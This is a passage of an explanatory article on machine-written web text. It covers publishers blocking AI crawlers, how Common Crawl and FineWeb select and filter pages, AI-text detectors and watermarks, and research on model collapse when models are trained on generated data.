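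Blocking AI crawlers may reduce a publisher's traffic. Zhao and Berman found that about 75% of top news publishers had blocked the crawlers, and that weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking. Records of human browsing gave a similar but less precise estimate, so the drop probably wasn't only in bot visits. However, publishers chose when to block, and those already losing readers may have been more likely to do so. Chatbots also sent news sites very few visitors at the time, so it is hard to see how blocking alone could cause a 7% loss. Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024.

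Blocking can also make a site less visible in AI answers. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including CNN and the BBC. All 21 had blocked Google-Extended, the setting that controls whether Google may use a site to train Gemini or support its answers. AI Overviews also cited sites less often if they blocked Google-Extended, although Google says the setting doesn't affect AI Overviews. The researchers adjusted for popularity and subject, but sites that block may differ in other ways, such as having a paywall.

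A newspaper has to weigh visibility against giving away its work, a choice that a content farm writing for answer engines doesn't face. If the newspaper blocks crawlers, dataset builders can still use older Common Crawl snapshots, so they mainly lose recent human text, from the years when machine text has been most common.

### Opting out and getting paid

Until 2026, a site could keep its text out of AI Overviews only by leaving Google Search or giving up its snippets, the short extracts that Google shows under ordinary links. In June, *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out, But Not The Data* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google was beginning to offer a separate opt-out control. The control was rolling out worldwide by the end of August, according to *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* (Schwartz, 2026).

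Radsch argues that letting publishers opt out one at a time will do little to reverse the damage. If one recipe site withdraws, Google can summarise another site's recipe, and the first site may still lose the click. A site would gain more if most of its competitors withdrew too.

Publishers now have somewhat better data for deciding whether to publish less or close their sites to crawlers. Google began reporting clicks from its AI features in December 2026, and said that half the sites appearing in them daily got a higher click rate there than in Search overall. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) didn't see a higher rate at most of the sites he checked, though he cautions that they aren't a fair sample. The reports can't show how many people read a summary and never visited any site.

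Payment could give publishers a reason to keep writing and to let crawlers in. Publishers including News Corp and the Financial Times have licensed their work to OpenAI. Such deals favour publishers with large archives and lawyers, and Radsch points out that the companies reducing publishers' traffic also set the terms. If a newspaper licenses its archive to one AI company and blocks other crawlers, that company's training data keeps the human text while public datasets lose it.

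Smaller sites might instead charge for each page a crawler fetches. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for much of the web, began testing such a system in July 2025 and started blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Whether these fees can replace the income from lost visits depends on how often crawlers return. The $200 article that lost 10,000 visits lost $100 of income, so at a hypothetical price of one cent per fetch, it would need 10,000 paid fetches to recover that amount. A crawler gathering training data may need the article only once. An answer engine might fetch it every time someone asks a related question, but it can also store a copy or use a free page from another site, such as a content farm.

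## What dataset builders collect and keep

A page open to crawlers enters a training dataset only if a crawler picks it from billions of known addresses and the dataset builder's filters keep it. Those filters can raise or lower the machine-written share of the text. Common quality classifiers give high scores to tidy, encyclopedia-like prose, which language models produce easily, but low scores to many of the subjects that machine text covers. The published tests don't show which effect is larger.

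### How Common Crawl picks its pages

Common Crawl used to depend on lists of addresses that other companies donated. Since 2017 it has chosen pages almost entirely automatically. Baack, who interviewed its director and its main crawl engineer, describes a database that held 25 billion addresses in August 2023. Each page's initial score is the harmonic centrality of its domain, and the software raises the score of pages that the crawler has never fetched or hasn't fetched for some time. A monthly quota, then about three billion pages, determines how far down the ranking the crawler goes, and there is no fixed minimum score. The director said that a crawl ten times larger would reach lower-ranked pages and bring back more junk. About half of the addresses in each crawl had been in an earlier one.

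Links also affect which pages the crawler finds. For its January 2019 crawl, Common Crawl took new addresses from sitemaps, feeds, and a side crawl that followed links up to six steps from the home pages of the 50 million top-ranked hosts and domains.

When Common Crawl (2017) released its first ranking of this kind, it wrote that spam had less influence on harmonic centrality. This is probably because, under the formula, a content farm that links 32 of its sites to one another adds at most 31 points to each site's score, while a well-connected site can score hundreds of thousands. But a single link from a well-connected site can raise a score enormously. Suppose a popular site has 100,000 sites one link away and a million sites two links away, for a score of 100,000 + 500,000 = 600,000. If it links to a new site, those other sites are each one step further from the new site, which scores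 1 + 50,000 + 333,333, or about 383,000. That is 64% of the popular site's score from one link. PageRank would have divided the popular site's score among all its outgoing links.

Search marketers have noticed these scores. Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, describes a free tool that shows them for about 18 million domains. Burns, who works at Common Crawl, advises that one link from a site in the web's core could help more than dozens from isolated sites. An old domain with such a link would therefore be useful to a content farm even if Google no longer ranked the domain.

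Common Crawl intervenes manually when its crawler gets stuck in networks of junk pages, but otherwise it doesn't judge content. Its director told Baack that model builders should deal with unwanted pages when they use the data. A builder who takes only the August 2026 snapshot therefore starts with a machine-written or machine-edited share of 23.6%, by Visokay and colleagues' estimate. But few datasets use a single snapshot. Based on the same researchers' growth rates, a builder who weighted ten years of snapshots equally would start with a share of only 4% to 5%.

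### From upvotes to resemblance

Early builders used people's attention as a filter. OpenAI trained its 2019 model, GPT-2, on WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma (roughly upvotes minus downvotes). For GPT-3, it trained a classifier on WebText, Wikipedia and books, then used the classifier to select pages from Common Crawl.

The GPT-3 classifier was much easier to pass than WebText's filter. A kettle article needed a link in a post that several Reddit users liked to get into WebText, but it only had to read like articles with such links to pass the classifier. Baack cites a warning that strict filtering can favour pages "superficially resembling the high quality data". Reddit votes were also an imperfect guide, because Reddit's users are not typical of readers in general. Some builders use links more directly. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*,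 a 2025 paper on filtering methods, lists PageRank among the scores for deciding which documents to keep.

### FineWeb step by step

Most companies treat their filtering methods as trade secrets. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the best-documented public pipelines. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used it to build FineWeb from 96 Common Crawl snapshots.

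| Step | What it removes | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction, address blocklist, language filter, basic quality and repetition rules | Menus, adult sites, pages not in English, repetitive text | 36 trillion |
| Removal of near-duplicates within each snapshot | Pages about 75% similar or more | 20 trillion |
| Further rules on punctuation, repeated lines and short lines | Lists, page furniture, leftover code | 15 trillion (FineWeb) |
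| Quality classifier | Pages that score below 3 out of 5 for educational value | 1.3 trillion (FineWeb-Edu) |

Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but Penedo and colleagues found too many navigation menus in them, so they extracted the text again from the original pages. They kept a page as English if a language classifier gave it a score of at least 0.65.

To find near-duplicates, the software turns each page's five-word sequences into 112 numerical fingerprints, arranged in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in any group. If p is the proportion of their combined five-word sequences that the two pages share, the chance of a match is:

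1 − (1 − p⁸)¹⁴

Deduplication has a 92% chance of matching two pages that share 80% of their sequences, but a 5% chance if they share half. If a language model worded a thousand kettle articles differently, nearly all of them would stay in the dataset, even if they gave the same advice.

When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once, the resulting models were little better than those trained without this step. It deleted 90% of the text in a 2013 snapshot, and the remaining 10% had more advertisements and incoherent keyword lists than the deleted part. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot gave better results, so they did that instead. A page that stayed online for a decade can therefore appear in the dataset dozens of times, while an article from the final year can appear only a few times. This probably lowers the machine-written share, because pages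 with many copies tend to be older than ChatGPT.

Once the web text is ready, dataset builders finish by setting mixing weights, the proportions of training text drawn from each source. Baack notes that most builders combine web crawls with smaller collections such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and books. If web text makes up 60% of the mix, 14% of that web text is machine-written, and the other sources contain no machine text, then 8.4% of the whole mix is machine-written.

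### When a filter raises the machine share

Let s be the machine-written share of the crawl, a the proportion of machine pages that pass the filters, and h the proportion of human pages that pass. The machine-written share of what remains is:

corpus share = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × h)

If a crawl is 25% machine text and a filter passes 15% of machine pages and 10% of human pages, the machine share of the corpus is 3.75 / (3.75 + 7.5), or 33%. If the filter passes only 5% of machine pages, the share is 1.25 / (1.25 + 7.5), or 14%. The filter changes the share only through the ratio of the two pass rates, so its overall strictness doesn't matter.

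Simple filtering rules can't change the machine-written share of a dataset much. He and Govindan applied a standard set of these rules to pages that Common Crawl had archived since 2020, and about 85% of the pages with enough English text passed. If 25% of such pages were machine-written before filtering and all the machine-written ones passed, their share would rise only to 29%. Quality classifiers often remove more than 90% of the text, so they can change the share far more.

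### What quality classifiers score highly

Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb-Edu by filtering FineWeb for educational pages. They had Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. They then trained a much smaller model to predict those scores, since running Llama on the whole dataset would have cost too much. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised a model's score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

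DCLM, another dataset from 2024, relied on model-written examples instead. According to *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English language models, DCLM's classifier learned to separate ordinary web text from good examples, which were model-generated instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. *GneissWeb* (2025) reused that classifier and added a second one, trained partly on synthetic text and partly on pages that a language model had rated highly.

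This kind of classifier can strongly favour a format. *Gaperon* describes hiding questions from standard AI tests in a large web collection and scoring all the text. Keeping only the top 5% by DCLM's classifier would make a model about 20 times as likely to be trained on one of those questions. Chatbots write in a similar question-and-answer style, so the classifier may favour their text too, though the experiment didn't test that.

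The most direct evidence on machine style comes from Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* They had Qwen 2.5 72B, an Alibaba model, rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Three quality classifiers then scored both versions. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and from about 1.2 to 1.6 with two from Nvidia. Scores rose in all 26 subject categories. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the pages went from failing to passing at the usual threshold of 3.

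FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 8% of FineWeb, so getting another 6% of pages through its filter would be a large change. If machine rewriting did that, and every page that already passed still did, 14% of machine versions would pass, compared with 8% of human versions. A crawl with 25% machine text would then produce a dataset with about 37% machine text.

The real figure is probably lower, for two reasons. First, the instruction asked for an encyclopedia style, and a content farm's slideshow or a shop's product page won't read like Wikipedia. Second, the rewritten pages kept the subjects of the originals, while real machine-written pages are more commercial than human ones. FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours education and history over business, entertainment, travel and real estate, so many pages from roofers and online shops would fail it, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

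But the classifier also removes a lot of informal human writing. Penedo and colleagues tested how well models trained on each dataset predicted other kinds of text, measured by perplexity (lower is better). On a sample of Reddit posts, the FineWeb model scored 23.8 and the FineWeb-Edu model 29.9. On tweets in African American English, they scored 247 and 575 respectively. Reddit has little machine text, so a filter that discards writing like Reddit's removes mostly human pages.

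If two articles cover the same school subject, the machine-written one is probably more likely to pass a dataset builder's filter. Across the whole web, machine-written pages could pass more or less often than human-written ones. A builder could compare the two pass rates by running a detector on a random sample of pages before and after filtering. A few hundred thousand pages would be enough, and they should come from 2025 or 2026, because earlier snapshots contain too little machine text for a precise answer.

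### What the released datasets show

Audits of datasets have looked for traces of machine text rather than its overall share. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* report counted phrases that ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve", "rich tapestry" and "it's important to note", in each snapshot. Their frequency stayed about level until early 2023 and then rose steeply. People also use these phrases, and much machine text doesn't contain them, so the count shows growth but not the percentage of text that is machine-written. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that public filters select documents by format without checking whether the content is correct.

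Hugging Face also tested whether the newer snapshots were worse to train on. It trained two models on each of the 96 snapshots. Each model had 1.8 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and was trained on 27 billion tokens. Models trained on some snapshots did far worse than others, but those trained on the latest snapshots did well. Hugging Face concluded that machine text didn't seem to do drastic harm and might even have helped.

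The result is reassuring only about small amounts of machine text. Judging by Visokay and colleagues' growth rates, machine text made up roughly 7% of Common Crawl pages by early 2024, when FineWeb's snapshots end. The snapshots also differ in ways unrelated to machine text, and Hugging Face couldn't explain why some of the older ones performed badly. The tests mostly scored answers to multiple-choice questions, so they wouldn't have shown whether the models' own writing had become less varied.

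Filtering may matter less for very large training runs. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on either a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl or one of five filtered versions of it. The strictest filter, DCLM's full pipeline, kept 2.1% of the text. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample after enough passes through it. Most of these larger models even improved when the researchers added extra web pages with the words in random order.

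Mohri and colleagues predict that the complete, unfiltered 240-trillion-token collection could produce a better model than a filtered version once training uses about 10³⁰ operations. By their standard formula, that is around 700 times the computing needed to train a trillion-parameter model on the collection once, so builders with less computing still have good reason to filter.

The experiment also provides little evidence about machine-written text, because the whole collection dates from before 2023. A large model can easily tell scrambled words and random letters from ordinary prose. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that false content could be harmful if it looks just like good text, and a fluent article with wrong advice about kettles is one example.

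None of these comparisons removed the pages that a detector had flagged as machine-written. To test whether removing them helps, a builder could train three models on a recent snapshot: one on all the pages, a second without the flagged pages, and a third without an equal number of unflagged pages on the same subjects. If the second model did better than the third, removing machine text would have helped. The third model is necessary because removing a quarter of the pages also changes the amount of data and the mix of subjects.

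### Machine text that builders add on purpose

Dataset builders also generate text themselves. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) had language models rephrase web text, combined several classifiers and loosened the simple filtering rules. They wanted a larger dataset than strict filtering allows, since FineWeb-Edu and DCLM discard about 90% of the data. *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports that a dataset with equal amounts of synthetic and ordinary web text still gave better results overall.

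These results don't show that machine text from the web is harmless. A builder who rephrases pages chooses the originals, the model and the instructions, can check a sample against the sources, and can discard the batch if a test model trained on it gets worse. The builder doesn't know what originals, model or instructions produced a content farm's page. The page may be a copy of a copy, and its publisher made it to attract visitors.

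A dataset can contain both deliberately added synthetic text and machine-written text collected from the web. Suppose half of a corpus is deliberate synthetic text and the other half is web text, 14% of it machine-written. Language models wrote 57% of the corpus, but the corpus share is 7%, because it counts only machine-written text that nobody included on purpose. If the builder made the synthetic half by rephrasing that same web text, some of it would be machine rewrites of machine-written text, and readers couldn't tell this from the label "synthetic".

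### Keeping unwanted machine text out

The surest way to exclude machine-written text is to use only pages that a crawler copied before a cut-off date. A copy made before ChatGPT's release can't contain ChatGPT's text, though it may contain machine translation or the output of earlier models. The builder has to go by the date of the copy, because a publisher can rewrite an old page or put a false date on a new one. The supply of old text is limited. DCLM's filters reduced the 240 trillion tokens from before 2023 to about 3.8 trillion, which Mohri and colleagues say is too little for a trillion-parameter model by a standard rule of thumb. A model trained only on old pages would also have no information about events after the cut-off.

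Detectors let a builder keep recent pages, but good ones are expensive. At the rates He and Govindan estimated, checking a three-billion-page snapshot would cost about $600,000 with Binoculars and about $200 million with Pangram's commercial detector. A builder could spend less by running the detector after all other filters. If those filters kept 2% of the pages, the commercial detector would cost about $4 million, before any bulk discount.

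The benefit of filtering depends on how well the detector recognizes text from new models. A detector that catches 90% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of human ones would cut the machine-written share of a dataset from 25% to 3%. If it caught only 34%, as Pangram's detector did with GPT-5.4 at first, the share would fall only to 18%. Detectors also wrongly flag some kinds of human writing more than others. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of old pages that mix English with another language, so a builder who relied on it would lose more than a quarter of such human text.

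Watermarks avoid some of this guesswork because the model marks its text as it writes. Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026, according to the marketing agency Seer Interactive in *Google Is Not Going to Stop Ranking Your Claude-Assisted Content*. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google already uses for Gemini. When two words would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "cloudy", a secret key determines the choice instead of a random number. Anyone with the key can check how often a text's word choices match the key.

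In a simplified watermark with two options per choice, human text matches the key about half the time and unedited watermarked text always matches. If an editor replaces half of the marked words, about 75% of the choices will still match. Human text would match that often by chance about once in 50 tries with 20 choices, but less than once in a million with 100. A watermark can therefore remain detectable in a long article after heavy editing, but may not in a short post.

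Seer Interactive lists several limits of Claude's watermark that matter to dataset builders. The watermark shows that Claude was probably involved, but not whether it wrote the page or heavily edited a person's draft. Dense factual text carries less of the watermark because the model has less freedom in choosing words. A builder would also need each company's key or access to its detection service. Anthropic and about 190 other signatories agreed to an EU code that requires marking, but the code doesn't help with pages already online, and someone running a downloaded model can switch its watermark off.

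A builder could instead collect only from a list of trusted sites. This takes few resources but discards most of the web. The two least central groups in Visokay and colleagues' study held 70.5% of the pages, including those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals. The builder would also have to check the list regularly, since a new owner can fill an established publication with machine-written text, as Brown Brothers Media did. Even among the most central sites in the study, 11.6% of pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text.

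Licensed text costs more, but the supplier is known and can agree in the contract to disclose which articles used AI. Without that promise, a licence doesn't guarantee human writing. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. The audit detected AI use in roughly 9% of them, mostly at small local papers. A builder who pays for a newspaper's archive can at least ask for its pre-2022 articles separately.

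## What repeated training on machine text does to models

A model trained on machine text picks up some of the errors and tendencies of earlier models. If its output goes into the next model's training data, the errors can build up over generations. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality or variety model collapse. It appears reliably in experiments where each model trains only on the previous model's output. When the original data stay in the training set, the loss is usually small or levels off. The web is closer to this second case, but models trained on it could still lose some rare knowledge.

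### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The simplest example uses a bell curve instead of a language model. Suppose we model people's heights with two numbers, the mean and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). We measure 100 people and fit the first curve to their heights. Then we draw 100 made-up heights from that curve, fit a second curve to those alone, and repeat.

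A sample tends to be slightly less spread out around its own mean than the curve it came from. If we calculate the variance by dividing the sum of squared distances by the sample size n, its expected value after t generations is:

original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% a generation, to about 37% of the original after 100 generations. The loss is greatest among unusual heights. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and on the original curve about one person in 370 is more than three standard deviations from the mean. On a curve with the same mean and 37% of the variance, fewer than one in a million are that far from the mean.

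Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead, which removes the shrinkage on average but not in a typical run. The random errors multiply, so a few runs end with a much larger variance and most end with a smaller one. After 100 generations, the average variance over many runs still equals the original, but the median is about 36% of it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that even with this correction the variance goes to zero with probability 1. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse by single runs, because a developer trains one series of models and can't average over many.

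The mean also drifts, because each sample's mean differs slightly from the previous one and nothing corrects the error. After 100 generations it is typically about one original standard deviation from where it started. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that this drift, not the loss of rare values, is why the fitted curve moves ever further from the original in Shumailov's proof.

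Larger samples slow the loss of variance. With n = 10,000, the curve loses only about 1% of its expected variance in 100 generations. But a large dataset does much less to protect facts that appear only once or twice in it. If each new dataset is a random draw from the previous one, of the same size and with repeats allowed, a fact left out of one draw will be missing from every later dataset.

| Mentions in the original dataset | Chance the fact is gone after 1 generation | After 10 generations |
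|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% |
| 100 | practically zero | practically zero |

These chances are almost the same for a thousand pages as for a trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that the number of generations before total collapse, when only one item remains, is proportional to the dataset's size times its entropy, a measure of variety. By that formula, they write, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing. But facts mentioned only once start to disappear in the first generation.

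### The founding experiments

Shumailov and colleagues also ran the best-known experiment on language models. They fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, which improved its perplexity from 115 to 34. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next model on the continuations.

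In one version of the experiment, the training data contained no original text after the first round, and perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points over nine generations. In the other, the researchers added back a random 10% of the original data each round, and performance fell only slightly. One ninth-generation model responded to a passage about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

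The models with 10% original data also trained for ten passes over their data instead of five, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the original data. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so leaves out unusual wording from the start. Chatbot text is usually sampled more randomly, so it should lose variety more slowly.

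In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) varied the supply of real images used to train image generators. When each model trained only on generated images, quality and variety fell noticeably within five generations. Keeping the original photographs in the training set slowed the decline. When every generation included fresh real images, quality settled at a level that depended on the mix of real and generated images but not on how good the first model was.

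In a simulation with bell curves, a modest amount of generated data helped when fresh real data were scarce, because it carried over information from earlier real samples, but beyond a certain amount it made the model worse. The more real data there were, the smaller the proportion of generated data the model could be trained on without getting worse.

### Replacing the old data or adding to them

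Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out how much it matters whether old data remain. They used linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model trains on T real examples, whose values include random noise with variance σ². It then generates T new examples with the same amount of noise for the next model. Earlier research had shown that if each batch replaces the last, the t-th model's error on real data is:

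σ²d / (T − d − 1) × t

If the batches accumulate instead, the factor t becomes 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. At generation t, the newest batch is 1/t of the pool, so its noise moves the model 1/t as far. Because the error is a squared distance, that noise adds 1/t² as much error.

| Training data for the t-th model | Error of 10th model, relative to the first | Error of 100th model | Upper limit |
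|---|---|---|---|
| Newest batch only | 10 | 100 | none |
| Generated data only, but t times as much | 2.9 | 5.2 | none |
| All batches so far, including the real one | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

The middle row shows that a larger dataset isn't enough and that the real batch has to stay in the training data. Even in the last row, the generated data never improve the model. One real batch and 99 generated ones raise the error by 63%, while a hundred real batches would have cut it to about a hundredth of its starting value.

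Experiments with language models gave a similar result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size to train the next model. When the new stories replaced the old ones, later models became worse at predicting the original stories, and one eighth-generation model wrote "lovedk" for "loved". When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones instead, later models did as well as the first or better. They also trained models on collections that grew at the same rate but contained only generated stories. Those models still got worse, but more slowly than when the collection stayed the same size.

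GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, using a kindergarten vocabulary. The experiment is good evidence that keeping the old data helps models retain what was in it, but weaker evidence about human writing, which covers far more rare subjects. In a parallel test with photographs of faces, the models slowly got worse even when the old data was kept. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories.

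Dataset builders rarely train on everything that has accumulated. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a study in which models were trained on a sample of the growing pool of data, and their error also levelled off.

### Whether a small share of machine text stops progress

The main challenge to this reassuring picture comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They also studied linear regression, but asked what happens to a single model as its dataset grows while the synthetic share stays fixed. For large datasets, the error is approximately:

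σ²d/T + p²c²

T is now the total number of examples and p is the synthetic share. c² measures how far the synthetic data are from the truth, as the average squared difference between the values that the real and synthetic rules give for the same input. Adding data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error can't fall below p²c².

The table shows the effect for d = 100, σ² = 1 and c² = 0.5. We scale the errors so that 100,000 real examples give an error of 100.

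| Examples | All real | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 106 | 605 |
| 1 million | 10 | 15 | 510 |
| 10 million | 1 | 6 | 501 |

With 10% synthetic data, a hundred times as many examples hardly help. With 1%, the first tenfold increase helps almost as much as it would with real data, and the damage becomes serious only with larger increases. Dohmatob and colleagues mention 1% as an example of a harmful share, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites 0.1%, but the formula contains no threshold. Filtering helps because the floor depends on the square of the synthetic share, so cutting that share from 25% to 3% would lower the floor by a factor of about 70.

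Giving the synthetic examples less weight solves the problem only if their weight falls towards zero as the dataset grows. Dohmatob and colleagues also analysed a scheme that mixes in real data over several rounds. The scheme restored the normal gains from more data, but it required many examples known to be real and did worse than training on those examples alone.

The researchers tested the theory on language with a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, again with children's stories written by a language model serving as the real data. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the gains from further training data. The researchers expected the gains to stop eventually, which did happen in a test with handwritten digits, but the language experiment didn't run far enough to show it.

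*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, describes further ways synthetic data can change the returns from larger models and datasets. Models can even lose skills their predecessors had.

### How both results can hold

Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that the error need not grow without limit over successive generations of models, and Dohmatob and colleagues showed that it may stop falling as the dataset grows. These results are compatible because an error that stays constant satisfies both.

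They also treat the quality of the synthetic data differently. In the table above, c² stays at 0.5 however large the dataset becomes. But suppose that a model trained on T real examples produced the synthetic ones. Its own error is then about σ²d/T, so c² is also about σ²d/T, and the total becomes:

(σ²d/T) × (1 + p²)

This is at most twice the error from real data alone, and it keeps falling as T grows. The floor disappears because the generator improves along with the dataset. In an appendix, Dohmatob and colleagues make the same connection and derive the older replacement result from it, since c² grows with every generation that trains only on the previous one.

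For the web, much depends on whether the gap between machine and human text closes as models improve. Newer models make fewer factual errors, which should narrow it. But developers train chatbots to be clear and helpful rather than to write like the average web page, and publishers prompt them to write sales copy or shocking slideshows. These differences could remain however capable the models become. Dolezal and colleagues found that machine-written and machine-assisted sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, though similarity was low in both groups. They found no significant link between the amount of machine text and either factual errors or uniformity of style.

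A gap doesn't always make a model less useful, either. The error in these formulas measures how well a model predicts real data, but someone who asks how to descale a kettle wants a correct answer rather than a typical web page.

In the largest recent experiment, reported in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), researchers at Meta trained more than a thousand language models on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text, and models trained only on generated textbooks did notably worse in many subjects.

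These results are evidence against the idea that any synthetic text harms a model at practical sizes. But the Meta researchers chose the source pages and the instructions, and studied only one generation. A floor like the one in *Strong Model Collapse* could still appear with far more data.

### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. They then forecast what would happen to large models trained on the web, giving more weight to studies with realistic conditions.

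| What "collapse" means | Forecast for models trained on the web |
|---|---|
| Error on real data rises catastrophically | Won't happen |
| Error rises without limit over the generations | Won't happen |
| Error rises at all | No separate forecast |
| More data bring smaller gains than before | Possible |
| Rare kinds of data disappear | Will happen to an unknown extent |
| Whole categories disappear or blur together | Will happen to an unknown extent |
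| Variety falls towards zero | No separate forecast |
| Models produce things unlike any real data | No separate forecast |

In one experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues kept the real photographs in their image generators' training data and added generated ones. By the fifth generation, the generators' error had doubled and then levelled off. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. Alemohammad and colleagues counted it as collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse because the error had stopped rising.

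Different definitions of collapse also explain some contradictions in recent work. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes a model that trains only on synthetic data and doesn't collapse, because the data comes from a stable model. A fixed model can pass on its errors without making them worse each time. By the strictest definition, the model trained on its text would still have collapsed if it were any worse than one trained on real data.

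The forecast isn't an independent check on the accumulation result, since Schaeffer and co-author Sanmi Koyejo also worked on the Gerstgrasser study. It also depends on judgment about how to weigh the evidence. But it is more cautious than the paper's title might suggest, because it includes the loss of rare material.

### What selection can protect

Most of these experiments feed a model's output straight into the next dataset. On the web, people and software choose what to publish, show and keep, and their choices can add information that the model lacked.

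Suppose every article about kettles is correct at first, and in each generation 5% of the correct articles become wrong. After ten generations, only 60% are correct. Now suppose editors catch and discard half the wrong articles before each round of training. The share of correct articles then levels off at just under 95%. This works only if the editors know something about kettles. If they discarded articles for clumsy wording instead, and the wrong articles were as well written as the right ones, the errors would build up as before.

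*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) cites research in which outside information, such as a verifier's choices among generated examples, prevented models from declining. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) analyses a related approach in which generated examples are corrected before reuse, much as a technician might correct a heating firm's machine-drafted articles.

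Selection can also speed up the loss of variety. Say 60% of articles recommend vinegar for descaling and 40% recommend citric acid, and both work. If ranking and filtering double the odds in favour of the more common answer in each generation, only 2% of articles will recommend citric acid after five generations. Every article is still correct, so checking for errors would not reveal the loss.

Alemohammad and colleagues observed this trade-off in their image generators. When they sampled more typical images, quality held up but variety fell faster. In their simulations, this sampling also reduced the amount of generated data that a model could safely train on.

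Both kinds of selection occur on the web. Some editors correct facts, while a classifier that gives high scores to encyclopedia-like prose selects mostly for style. No experiment has measured the combined effect of publishing, ranking and filtering over several generations of language models.

### Which findings carry over to the web

The results for replaced data apply least to real training, because nobody deletes the web after training a model, and dataset builders can still use snapshots from before ChatGPT. People also keep publishing new text, which most of the accumulation studies leave out. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call their own setting in some sense "maximally pessimistic" because it adds only generated data after the first batch.

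The hundred generations in the bell curve example are also a long way off. If it takes a year for one model's text to be used to train the next, only about four cycles have passed since ChatGPT's release. A loss of 1% per cycle would still be hard to detect, though losing facts that are mentioned only once would take fewer cycles.

Dolezal and colleagues regard it as an open question whether collapse persists when training text comes from many different models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that variety among models helps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, cites a 2025 study in which models trained on a few synthetic sources were more fragile than those trained on many. Variety may help because one model can include a fact that another omits. This protection is weaker if the models learned from the same pages or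 from each other, because they then tend to omit the same facts.

Of the two main results, the bound for accumulated data better describes what happens over time with web data. Under it, runaway decline is unlikely as long as builders keep the old text. The slowdown in *Strong Model Collapse* could also occur, because the web's machine-written share is well above zero and some of the gap between machine and human text may be permanent. Nobody has measured anything like c² for web text, so the size of the slowdown is unknown. The pooled and filtered datasets that builders use may also contain a much smaller machine-written share than the latest snapshot.

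### How rare knowledge could still disappear

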